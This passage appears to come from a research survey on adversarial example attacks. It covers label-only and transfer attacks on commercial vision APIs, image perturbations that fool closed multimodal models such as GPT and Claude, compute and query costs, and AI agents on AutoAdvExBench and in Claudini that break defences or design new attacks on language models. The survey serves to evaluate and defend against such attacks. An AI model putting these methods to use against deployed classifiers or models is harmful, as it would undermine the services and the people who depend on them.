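Song and colleagues' own attack uses a multimodal language model to suggest changes to the background, weather or materials in a photograph, and an image editor to make them. It had the highest success rate on all eight networks and the lowest average number of queries on seven. But the edits have no norm limit, so its results aren't comparable with those of attacks that must stay within ε. The query count also excludes the computation needed to run a large image editor for every attempt.

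### Strong defences and the choice of surrogate

Djilani and colleagues tested black-box attacks against networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. They counted any change in the network's prediction as a success. The table shows results for an undefended ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Swin-L, a large transformer adversarially trained with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. All the surrogates in this test had ordinary training.

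| Attack | Queries to the target | Undefended ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, white-box | not applicable | not reported | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square, scores | up to 1,000 | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip, labels | up to 1,000 | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| TREMBA, surrogates and scores | up to about 4,000 | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES, surrogates and scores | about 20 | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
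| Momentum, surrogate only | none | 57.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

TREMBA trains a generator on surrogates and then searches the generator's inputs with NES. BASES attacks ten surrogates together and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each one. Both worked very well on the undefended network but almost never succeeded on the defended ones. Square did much better on the defended networks with at most a quarter of TREMBA's queries, probably because it doesn't depend on a surrogate, but it succeeded only about a third as often as AutoAttack did with full access.

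*RobustBlack* isn't clear about Square's exact rate on the undefended network. One passage gives 79% as the rate before adversarial training, but another links that figure to a limit of 16/255 with twice as many queries.

More queries helped somewhat, but only when the perturbation limit was loose. At 16/255, doubling TREMBA's queries raised its success rate on the defended ResNet-50 from 32.7% to 37.8%. A gain of five percentage points would matter to an attacker, though Djilani and colleagues call it negligible. At 4/255, TREMBA succeeded only 5.2% of the time even with four times the usual number of queries.

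One defence combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It resisted AutoAttack about as well as Swin-L did, but BASES succeeded against it 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that examples made on ordinary surrogates fool the ordinary network in the combination.

They then replaced the surrogates with adversarially trained ones. Against defended targets, this raised the success rate by about 6.4 percentage points on average. BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L, although one of the new surrogates was a smaller Swin network from the same developers, which favours the attacker. Against the undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered the success rate by 35 points on average, and BASES fell from 81.1% to 17.9%. The gradients of robust networks aligned better with each other than with those of ordinary networks, as one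 would expect from Demontis and colleagues' account of transfer.

These results partly conflict with *Defense That Attacks*, where surrogates trained to resist changes of only 2/255 did better even against ordinary targets, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Slightly robust surrogates may therefore work well against both ordinary and defended targets, and very robust ones only against defended targets. No experiment has tested this by varying the surrogate's robustness and ε together.

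The surrogate also has to stay robust while the attacker prepares it. The transfer attack LGV first retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate to collect many versions of it. The retraining reduced the surrogate's robust accuracy to zero, and LGV gained almost nothing from starting with a robust network.

### When queries have different prices

So far, every query has counted the same, although a flagged query can harm the attacker far more than an ordinary one. Salmani and colleagues therefore measure a total charge:

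total charge = c × flagged queries + other queries,

where c is the price of a flagged query relative to an ordinary one. Suppose attack A needs 1,000 queries, of which 500 are flagged, and attack B needs 5,000, of which 100 are flagged. If c is 1, A is five times cheaper. If c is 100, A costs 50,500 and B costs 14,900. The two cost the same when c is 11.

The table shows how four label-only attacks ranked on one ImageNet network. Each figure is the median ℓ2 perturbation over 500 images, so lower is better.

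| Attack | c = 2, total charge 10,000 | c = 1,000, total charge 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 1.21 | 9.97 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 | 23.72 |
| GeoDA | 2.80 | 10.80 |
| SurFree | 4.09 | 17.49 |

HopSkipJump drops from second place to last. Attacks like it usually make about half their queries on the side of the boundary where each query uses more of the budget, so the larger budget in the right-hand column allows only about 500 queries, compared with 6,700 on the left. HopSkipJump may have dropped partly because it does badly with few queries, whichever side they fall on. On a second network it was already last at c = 2, so the change in ranking depends on the classifier as well as on c.

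Salmani and colleagues also adapted the attacks to make fewer of the expensive queries. This had little effect at c = 2, but at c = 1,000 it cut HopSkipJump's median perturbation on the first network from 23.72 to 12.28 and GeoDA's from 10.80 to 5.78.

Minimizing flagged queries without limiting ordinary ones can be as wasteful as ignoring flagged queries. Salmani and colleagues estimate that an earlier stealthy version of HopSkipJump could make about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. At c = 1,000, the flagged queries would add 100,000 to the total charge and the ordinary ones a million. The best attack therefore depends on c, which Salmani and colleagues assumed and did not measure on a real service.

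## Tests on deployed commercial classifiers

Most of the targets discussed so far were networks that researchers could download, even when their attacks didn't use the networks' internal details. Researchers attacking a commercial service usually don't know its architecture, its training data or how it preprocesses images. The earliest trials dealt with this by training a surrogate model on the service's outputs.

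### Training a surrogate from a service's labels

Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only labels and starts with 100 images of the right kind, in this case handwritten digits. The method has four steps:

1. Query the service for the label of each image.
2. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
3. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel by 0.1, using the sign of the surrogate's gradient for that image's label.
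4. Query the new images, add them to the training set and return to step 2.

The surrogate's output changes quickly in the directions chosen in step 3, so the labels there reveal more about the service's boundaries than labels for random images would. However, the training set doubles every round, so three rounds take 800 queries and ten take 102,400.

Reservoir sampling stops the doubling by selecting a fixed number of images at random, each with equal probability. After three ordinary rounds, the attacker extends only 400 images per round, so ten rounds take 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries.

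Sampling made the surrogate somewhat less accurate. When the target was a neural network, a surrogate network gave the same label as the target on 89.3% of test digits with full doubling and 82.9% with sampling. Both runs also reversed the direction of step 3 every three rounds. Without that change, full doubling reached only 78.0%. A decision tree was much harder to copy, and the surrogate trained with sampling agreed with it 48.6% of the time.

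Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker can make any number of adversarial examples without another query, so these query counts aren't comparable with the queries per image in the previous section.

### The 2016 trials on Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images to Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API, which each trained a classifier automatically. Both classifiers were about 92% accurate. The researchers then trained surrogates on the classifiers' labels and used FGSM on the surrogates to alter 10,000 test digits. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misclassified. The 2,000-query runs used both sampling and the alternating direction, and the other runs used neither.

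| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

On Amazon, using eight times as many queries improved the neural network surrogate by nine percentage points but barely improved the logistic regression surrogate. On Google, the logistic regression surrogate did better with 2,000 queries than with 6,400, so how the attacker chose the queries mattered as well as their number.

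These rates would probably be much lower for photographs and small perturbations, because the images were simple digits and the perturbation limit was large (0.3), as in the laboratory transfer experiment. The rates also include the about 8% of digits that the services misclassified even without perturbation.

The Amazon result is less surprising given that the service trains a logistic regression model, as Papernot and colleagues later found in Amazon's documentation. The trial with a logistic regression surrogate therefore essentially repeated their laboratory test on models of that type, where nearly all examples transferred. Google had not disclosed its technique. When the researchers added adversarial examples to the training data and had Google train a new classifier, it still misclassified 94.2% of examples from a new surrogate after three rounds and 100% after six.

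### Commercial vision services

Google Cloud Vision, which comes already trained, returns several labels per image, from a list that Google doesn't publish, with scores that don't add up to 1. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of skiers, within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, to make the service label it "dog". The service ranked "dog" first, with a score of 91%, but still returned "snow" and "ice". This single demonstration shows that a targeted attack was possible but doesn't give a success rate. Ilyas and colleagues also cite an earlier transfer attack on another service, Clarifai, in which only 18% of the targeted examples worked.

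Mao, Fu and colleagues ran a much larger test on four services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022). They used nine attack methods on small surrogate models to alter 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, then sent the altered photographs to each service. The perturbation limit was again 0.1, which they acknowledge left some visible noise.

The researchers first had to decide what counted as an error. A service might label a picture of a baseball "sports", which is correct but isn't the ImageNet label. So for each class, they listed by hand which of the service's labels they would accept. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. An attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained.

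The next table gives averages over 162 combinations of ResNet surrogate and attack. The last column shows how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

| Service | Correct label lost | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because they tested few classes and chose the label lists and thresholds themselves. The averages are also for an attacker who picks a surrogate and method at random, and a skilled attacker would do better.

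Reported success rates are far higher for attacks that use the service's answers. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (BASES, 2022) used 20 surrogates against Google Cloud Vision and fooled it on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) tested a label-only attack on four services at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 100% of images on Google and Imagga, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent, with averages of 19 or 20 queries. The best older attack reached 53% on Google and 33% on Tencent.

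The four results on Google Cloud Vision look like a steep decline in robustness, but the tests had little in common.

| Test | Photographs | ℓ∞ limit | Queries per image | What counts as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | 1 | 0.1 | not reported | chosen label comes first | 1 of 1 |
| Mao and colleagues, 2022 | 200 | 0.1 | none during the attack | no acceptable label left | 23.2% |
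| BASES, 2022 | 100 | 0.047 | 2.9 | any other top label | 91% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | not reported | 0.05 | 19 | any other top label | 100% |

The last two tests used a much more lenient rule. Google labelled the original skiing photograph both "skiing" and "ski", and swapping the order of those labels would count as a success. When a service uses a long list of overlapping labels, their order can change even though the service still recognises the object. This may explain why the services seemed easier to fool than an ordinary laboratory network. Liu and colleagues' attack fooled a ResNet-50 on only 55% of images within 50 queries at the same limit.

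### Where the services differ from laboratory targets

FGSM transferred better than iterative attacks on the commercial services, as it had in laboratory tests. Mao and colleagues found that FGSM's misclassification rate was about 7 percentage points higher than PGD's and 12 points higher than Carlini–Wagner's. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack without its optional margin, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

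Other laboratory findings held up less well:

- **Simple surrogates.** Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates transfer better. On the services, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did about equally well on the photographs, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about eight points. The two studies measured different things, since Mao and colleagues counted layers while Demontis and colleagues varied how closely a model could fit its data.
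- **The best architecture.** An earlier laboratory study had found that examples made on VGG networks transferred widely and most others hardly at all outside their own family. No family dominated on the services.
- **Accurate surrogates.** Pretraining made the surrogates about five points more accurate. It raised the rate at which the services returned the surrogate's wrong label by two points, but lowered the ordinary misclassification rate by about the same amount.
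- **Targeted attacks.** Earlier work had found that targeted examples almost never transfer, while here the wrong label appeared up to 10% of the time. However, the "target" was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, and the correct label could remain alongside it. That is easier than forcing a label chosen in advance.

Surprisingly, random noise succeeded far more often than the gradient-based attacks did on average, on every service. Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 at random, and tried up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images lost their correct label 39.1% of the time on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon.

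Across all the attacks, the misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the perturbation's ℓ2 length, so part of FGSM's success probably comes from its larger perturbations rather than from a better direction. The noise result may also overstate how well random noise works, because images on which noise fools the surrogate are probably easy to misclassify. A control using noise that wasn't selected for fooling the surrogate would show how much the gradient added.

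### Multimodal models in 2026

Recent tests often target commercial models that describe images in words, as in the GPT-4o experiment with ensembles of surrogates. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs so that each would resemble a different target picture to five public image encoders. They kept the changes within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and made the examples without querying the commercial models. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture a similarity score of at least 0.5.

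The table compares the paper's attack with MPCAttack, the strongest older method on average. The tests covered GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026.

| Model | New attack | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 67.3% |
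| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

Newer versions were not consistently harder to fool. The latest GPT and Claude models resisted slightly better than their predecessors, and the latest Gemini slightly worse. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a rise from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested a different task, deciding whether a picture matches a caption, and found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models.

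The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, but it rarely counts a chance resemblance as a success, since the weakest attack in Jia and colleagues' comparison averaged only 0.1% across six commercial models. Success rates are much lower at a stricter threshold. FOA-Attack, an earlier method, scored 29.6% on GPT-5.4 and 47.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Jia and colleagues' test at 0.5. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports 0.6% and 3.5% for the same method at 0.9, though the surrogates may have differed. An attacker can therefore often get the target picture's main subject into the description, but the description seldom closely matches that of the target picture.

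### What the researchers could not control

In a test on a live service, the attacker doesn't know details such as the training data, the label list and any processing of the image. A success shows that the attack can work despite all these unknowns at once, which no laboratory test can do. A failure is harder to interpret, because the researchers can't tell which part of the system stopped the attack.

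Preprocessing alone can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Jia and colleagues simulated it by altering their images before sending them to six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered average success only from 85.5% to 80.3%, but a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. JPEG compression has a larger effect on some other attacks. In a laboratory test on ResNet152V2, *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) found that few examples from SimBA, which builds its perturbation from many small changes, still worked after compression. An attacker who queries the live service gets answers that already reflect its preprocessing, whereas examples in a transfer attack have to work after preprocessing without the attacker getting that feedback.

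The model behind a service can also change without notice, so "Google Cloud Vision" may not refer to the same model in 2018 and 2026. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) tested commercial services on the same data in April 2020 and April 2021, and accuracy shifted by more than one percentage point in about a third of the 36 service-dataset pairs. *HAPI* (2022) found that the share of changed predictions was often larger than the change in accuracy, because an update can correct some mistakes and introduce others. An adversarial example might therefore start or stop working even if the service's accuracy hardly changes.

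Many samples are small, partly because every query costs money. *On Success and Simplicity* used 5,000 image-text pairs on open models but only 1,000 on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success against Baidu's service, counting an attack as successful if the top three labels were wrong. It tested only 50 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports beating rival attacks on Baidu by at least five percentage points, or three of its 60 images. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports lower confidence in the correct label on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition, but gives only examples.

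An attack's average can depend a lot on the choice of images. On the same six commercial models, Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 75.0% with 1,000 image pairs and 85.5% with the 100 pairs they used for side experiments. The two strongest older attacks also did about ten points better on the smaller set, so those 100 pairs were probably easier than average.

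## Measured time, money and labour of attack and defence

Few studies directly measure the hours, hardware and wages that attack and defence require, rather than more convenient units such as passes and queries. Those that do often compare the resources needed to attack one input with those needed to train a whole classifier.

### A grid of attacks on support vector machines

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, attacked SVMs with linear, polynomial and RBF kernels. SVMs train much faster than neural networks, which left time for more attacks. Each attack was a PGD run with one combination of four settings:

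- the perturbation limit, with eight values from 0.001 to 1
- the step size, with five values from 0.0001 to 1
- the number of steps: 1, 10, 100 or 1,000
- the batch size, or how many inputs the attack processes at once: 1, 10, 100 or 1,000.

The full grid has 8 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 640 combinations. Each attack ran on its own core of a 128-core processor, so the grid would take about five rounds if all the attacks take equally long. The researchers scaled the data so that a limit of 1 lets every feature change by up to one standard deviation.

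Running time predicted success poorly. Its correlation with the error rate was 0.18, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in error. The correlation was 0.54 for the step size and 0.34 for the perturbation limit.

This result is not very surprising, because the grid includes many slow attacks that had no chance of working. An attack with 1,000 steps and a limit of 0.001 takes a long time, but effective attacks needed a limit of about 0.1 on the linear and polynomial SVMs and 0.5 on the RBF ones. On a linear SVM, one large step is already an exact ℓ∞ attack, so more steps add nothing. The result is good evidence that computing time can't make up for badly chosen settings, but it doesn't show whether more steps help once the settings are right, as they did on several neural networks with masked gradients.

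The main data were two artificial clouds of normally distributed points near opposite corners of a hypercube. With two classes of equal size, a feature's variance is its variance within each class plus the square of half the gap between the class averages, so one standard deviation is at least half the gap. An attacker who shifts every feature by one standard deviation can therefore move a typical member of one class at least halfway to the other, where the original label may no longer be correct. Meyers and colleagues argue that such changes would look normal in numerical data, though they concede in their conclusion that people might find them obvious. They also report similar problems on real data about network intrusions and Twitter users.

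The attacker's stated goal was also unusual. It was to make the classifier give at least one input a wrong label with more than 99% confidence. For the three-input linear classifier with a score of 0.9, changing each input by 0.26 flips the label. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, 99% confidence in the wrong label requires a score of −4.6, and so a change of 1.57 per input. An attack that moves in small steps would need six times as many steps to reach that confidence as to flip the label. The correlation of 0.18 is for the error rate, so time may matter more for the researchers' goal of 99% confidence.

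### One round of retraining and many

Meyers and colleagues then retrained their SVMs on adversarial examples for 20 rounds. In their abstract, they say this increases computing time exponentially, but in their results section they describe the growth as linear.

A single round of adversarial training only multiplies the training time by a constant. If the defender adds one adversarial copy of each of n training examples, the training set doubles to 2n. Training an SVM takes at least on the order of n² comparisons between examples, so retraining takes about four times as long as the first run, however large n is.

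Over many rounds, the growth in training time depends on how many examples the defender adds each time. The table starts from 10,000 examples, the number Meyers and colleagues used for retraining, and assumes that training time grows with the square of the training set's size.

| Rounds | Set doubles every round | Set grows by 1,000 every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 examples, 4 times the training time | 11,000 examples, 1.2 times |
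| 5 | 320,000 examples, 1,024 times | 15,000 examples, 2.3 times |
| 20 | 10 billion examples, 1 trillion times | 30,000 examples, 9 times |

The linear description fits the experiment better, because exponential growth would require doubling, and nobody could have run 20 rounds of doubling on one machine. Growth may be somewhat faster than the set's size implies, because adversarial examples blur the border between the classes and leave the SVM with more support vectors, the training examples it must keep to make predictions.

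Retraining raised the error rate on unaltered data from 0.02% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, and a strong attack on the retrained SVMs still took only milliseconds. (The 0.02% is hard to reconcile with the paper's own plots, where accuracy on unaltered data stays below about 75%.) The researchers labelled every added example "malicious", whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps the correct label for each altered example. Labelling a slightly altered harmless input "malicious" teaches the classifier to reject similar harmless inputs. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the kind of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used.

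### Training time and time to failure

Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), compares the time it takes to train a neural network with the time the network survives under attack. This measure, called the training rate and survival heuristic, first appeared in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024).

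Survival analysis comes from medicine and engineering, where it predicts how long a patient or a machine part will last. Its basic quantity is the hazard h(t), the rate of failure at time t among those that have survived until then. Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives H(t), and the probability of surviving that long is

S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

In a survival model of attacks, a failure is a successful adversarial example. The fitted model predicts the time until failure from properties such as the network's depth, its preprocessing and the size of the perturbation. It can also use data from attacks that ran out of time, which an average over successful attacks leaves out.

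The cost of training is the hourly price of the hardware times the training time per example times the number of examples. The attacker's cost is the hourly price times the attack time per input times the number of attacked inputs. If both sides use similar hardware, the hourly price cancels out of the comparison. Meyers calls a network broken if training takes longer per example than finding an adversarial example.

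Suppose a network trains for 10 hours on 50,000 images, or 0.72 seconds per image. If the attack has a constant hazard of 5 per second, the network's expected survival time is 0.2 seconds, and it has a 37% chance of surviving that long. The ratio of training time per image to expected survival time is 0.72/0.2 = 3.6, which is above 1, so the network counts as broken.

Dividing by the number of training examples means that a larger training set can lower the ratio. If the defender spreads the same ten hours over 500,000 images, the ratio falls to 0.36 and the network passes, even if the attack still takes 0.2 seconds. The ratio also falls if the network takes longer to make a prediction, because every attack step requires one.

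Deeper networks survived slightly longer than shallow ones, but mainly because of this second effect, as they were slower to run. Their training times far exceeded their survival times. The paper calls ResNet "hopelessly insecure" against even the simplest white-box attacks. This description is fair for undefended networks but too strong for adversarially trained ones, since AutoAttack failed on more than half of the images against Djilani and colleagues' defended ResNet-50.

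In a thesis, Meyers (2024) extended the analysis to electricity use and monetary cost on several kinds of hardware, and concluded that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. A slower chip also slows the attack, so a model that survives longer on cheap hardware does not necessarily take a larger perturbation to fool.

### A common basis for training and attack

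Published training times vary widely with the hardware and the method. *AccelAT* (2022) reports that adversarially training a ResNet-20 on small photographs took about 40 hours on a Tesla K40c graphics card, and that a better learning-rate schedule gave the same result in about half the time. *Blind Adversarial Training* (2020) reports about an hour for MNIST and a few hours for CIFAR-10 on a single V100, a much faster card.

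Counting passes removes the effect of hardware differences. With ten-step PGD, the standard recipe in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020), adversarial training takes 22 passes per image in each epoch, compared with 2 for ordinary training. For 50,000 images and 100 epochs, that is 110 million passes instead of 10 million. The next table uses pass counts from earlier sections to show how many inputs could be attacked with 110 million passes.

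| Attack | Passes per input | Inputs for 110 million passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 20 | 5.5 million |
| AutoAttack, on a network with 67.8% robust accuracy | 6,691 | about 16,400 |
| Carlini–Wagner, full search on CIFAR-10 | about 72,000 | about 1,500 |

Attacking one input takes far less computation than training the network, whichever attack is used. But the defender trains once and then uses the network on every later input, while the attacker has to run the attack again for each new input. Spread over a billion predictions, 110 million training passes come to 0.11 passes per prediction. A claim that attack takes thousands of times less computation than defence therefore means little without the number of inputs each side has to handle.

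The defender's costs don't matter to some attackers. Someone who wants to get one malicious file past a filter compares the cost of the attack with what the file is worth. Adversarial training affects this attacker only by lowering the chance of success or requiring a larger change to the file.

The number of passes per successful adversarial example is more useful here, because it also counts failed attempts. On AttackBench's extra-data network, the first stage of AutoAttack took 196 passes per image and fooled the network on about 21% of the images it otherwise classified correctly, or roughly 930 passes per success. The full pipeline took 6,683 passes per image and raised the share to about 25%, or some 27,000 passes per success. An evaluator needs the full pipeline to find those additional failures, but an attacker who can choose among many inputs can stop after the first stage and move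 on to an easier input.

### A classifier with an optimisation inside

Some classifiers make every attack step slow. Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, studied classifiers that label an image from the parameters of a small network fitted to it, rather than directly from its pixels. The small network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its brightness. Fitting it took 10 optimisation steps for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 500 for ModelNet10, a collection of 3D shapes.

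The attacker still changes the pixels, so each step of PGD has to repeat the fit and then carry the gradient back through all of it. Shor and colleagues tried this full attack and several shortcuts:

- **TMO** runs only five fitting steps, starting from the finished fit for the original image.
- **BOTTOM** runs the whole fit but carries the gradient through five steps at a time.
- **Implicit differentiation** estimates the gradient from the end of the fit alone, assuming that the fit has fully converged.

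The table gives the time per image on an RTX 2080 graphics card and the accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under attack. Accuracy without an attack was 89.1%.

| Attack | Time per image | Accuracy at 8/256 | Accuracy at 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD, 100 steps | 9.8 s | 67.0% | 48.0% |
| TMO | 2.5 s | 64.0% | 37.0% |
| BOTTOM | 10.3 s | 65.8% | 34.1% |
| Implicit differentiation | 14.0 s | 79.2% | 69.0% |
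| AutoAttack | 427 s | 64.5% | 5.0% |

TMO took a quarter of the time of full PGD and did more damage at both perturbation limits, 8/256 and 32/256. Shor and colleagues think that the gradient fades as it passes back through the fit, which would explain why full PGD did worse despite being more exact. TMO matched AutoAttack at 8/256 in less than a hundredth of the time, but AutoAttack was far stronger at 32/256.

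Shor and colleagues estimate that when the inner optimisation runs for 100 steps, a prediction takes 1.5 seconds and an attack takes 150 seconds. They present this hundredfold gap as an obstacle to attackers, but it arises because the attack itself has 100 steps, each of which repeats the inner optimisation. A 100-step attack on an ordinary network also takes at least 100 times as long as one prediction. The inner optimisation slows down ordinary users as well as attackers.

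Memory is an obstacle more specific to the attacker, since a user making a prediction doesn't have to store the whole fit. Full PGD on ModelNet10 needs about 0.17 GB of graphics memory for each fitting step, or 85 GB for 500 steps, so the researchers did not run it. An attacker could reduce this to about 4 GB by saving the state of the fit every 25 steps and recomputing one stretch at a time, which would add the time needed to run the fit once more. Implicit differentiation needed just under 1 GB regardless of the number of steps.

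The extra computation did not make the classifier robust. Shor and colleagues also tried the stand-in technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, skipping the fit on the backward pass. With five restarts and a perturbation limit of only 4/256, accuracy fell to 16.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 9.5% on MNIST. The classifier had been masking its gradients, and an attack that avoids the extra computation got around this.

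The MNIST figure of 9.5% needs an independent check. A change of 4/256 in all 784 pixels has an ℓ2 length of 0.44, while the full Carlini–Wagner search needed an average of 1.40 to fool an ordinary MNIST network. If 9.5% is right, the weight-space classifier is much easier to fool than an ordinary one, yet Shor and colleagues say it remains more robust. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, left 96.8% accuracy at the same limit. The stand-in attack also reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 7.6%, when the limit rose to 32/256.

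### The labour of breaking a defence

None of these times includes the work of designing the attack. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can do that work. Its first version (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 from an online course that had rewritten published defences as simple exercises.

The researchers found 211 suitable papers with public code, but most of the implementations still didn't run after a few hours of manual work on each. They ended up with defences from 46 papers.

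The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions within the usual ℓ∞ limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these falls below half its ordinary accuracy. The agent works through four tasks in order. The table shows the number of research defences, out of 51, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version, completed each task.

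| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier on an image and get its class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful attack direction with FGSM | 13 |
| Break the defence with an iterative attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first task, which is ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When an agent had a working gradient but the defence masked the useful direction, the agent never found the right fix, although human experts have repeatedly solved that problem.

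Model fees ranged from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. A run took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card. It is unclear whether this covers one defence or all 75, but the low fees suggest all 75, or 19 to 45 minutes each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six research defences at about $4.30 in fees per break, excluding the graphics card and the labour of building the agent. Carlini and colleagues did not time human experts on the same tasks, so we can't calculate how much labour the agents would save.

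The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has stronger results. Their best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences and 37% of those from research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. The two models were 4 percentage points apart on the exercises but 17 apart on research code, so results on tidy teaching code were a poor guide to performance on real research code.

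Some of the research defences may really work, so an agent can't be expected to break all of them. AttackBench's extra-data network, for example, keeps about 68% accuracy under AutoAttack, and an attack counts as a break only if it cuts accuracy below 46%, half the network's ordinary accuracy. The 37% is therefore lower than the share of breakable defences that the agents broke. However, some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training, although adding the attack paper to an agent's instructions made little difference.

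These scores come from 2025 agents, and the project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents can probably do much more. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help designed new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods under a fixed computing budget. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.
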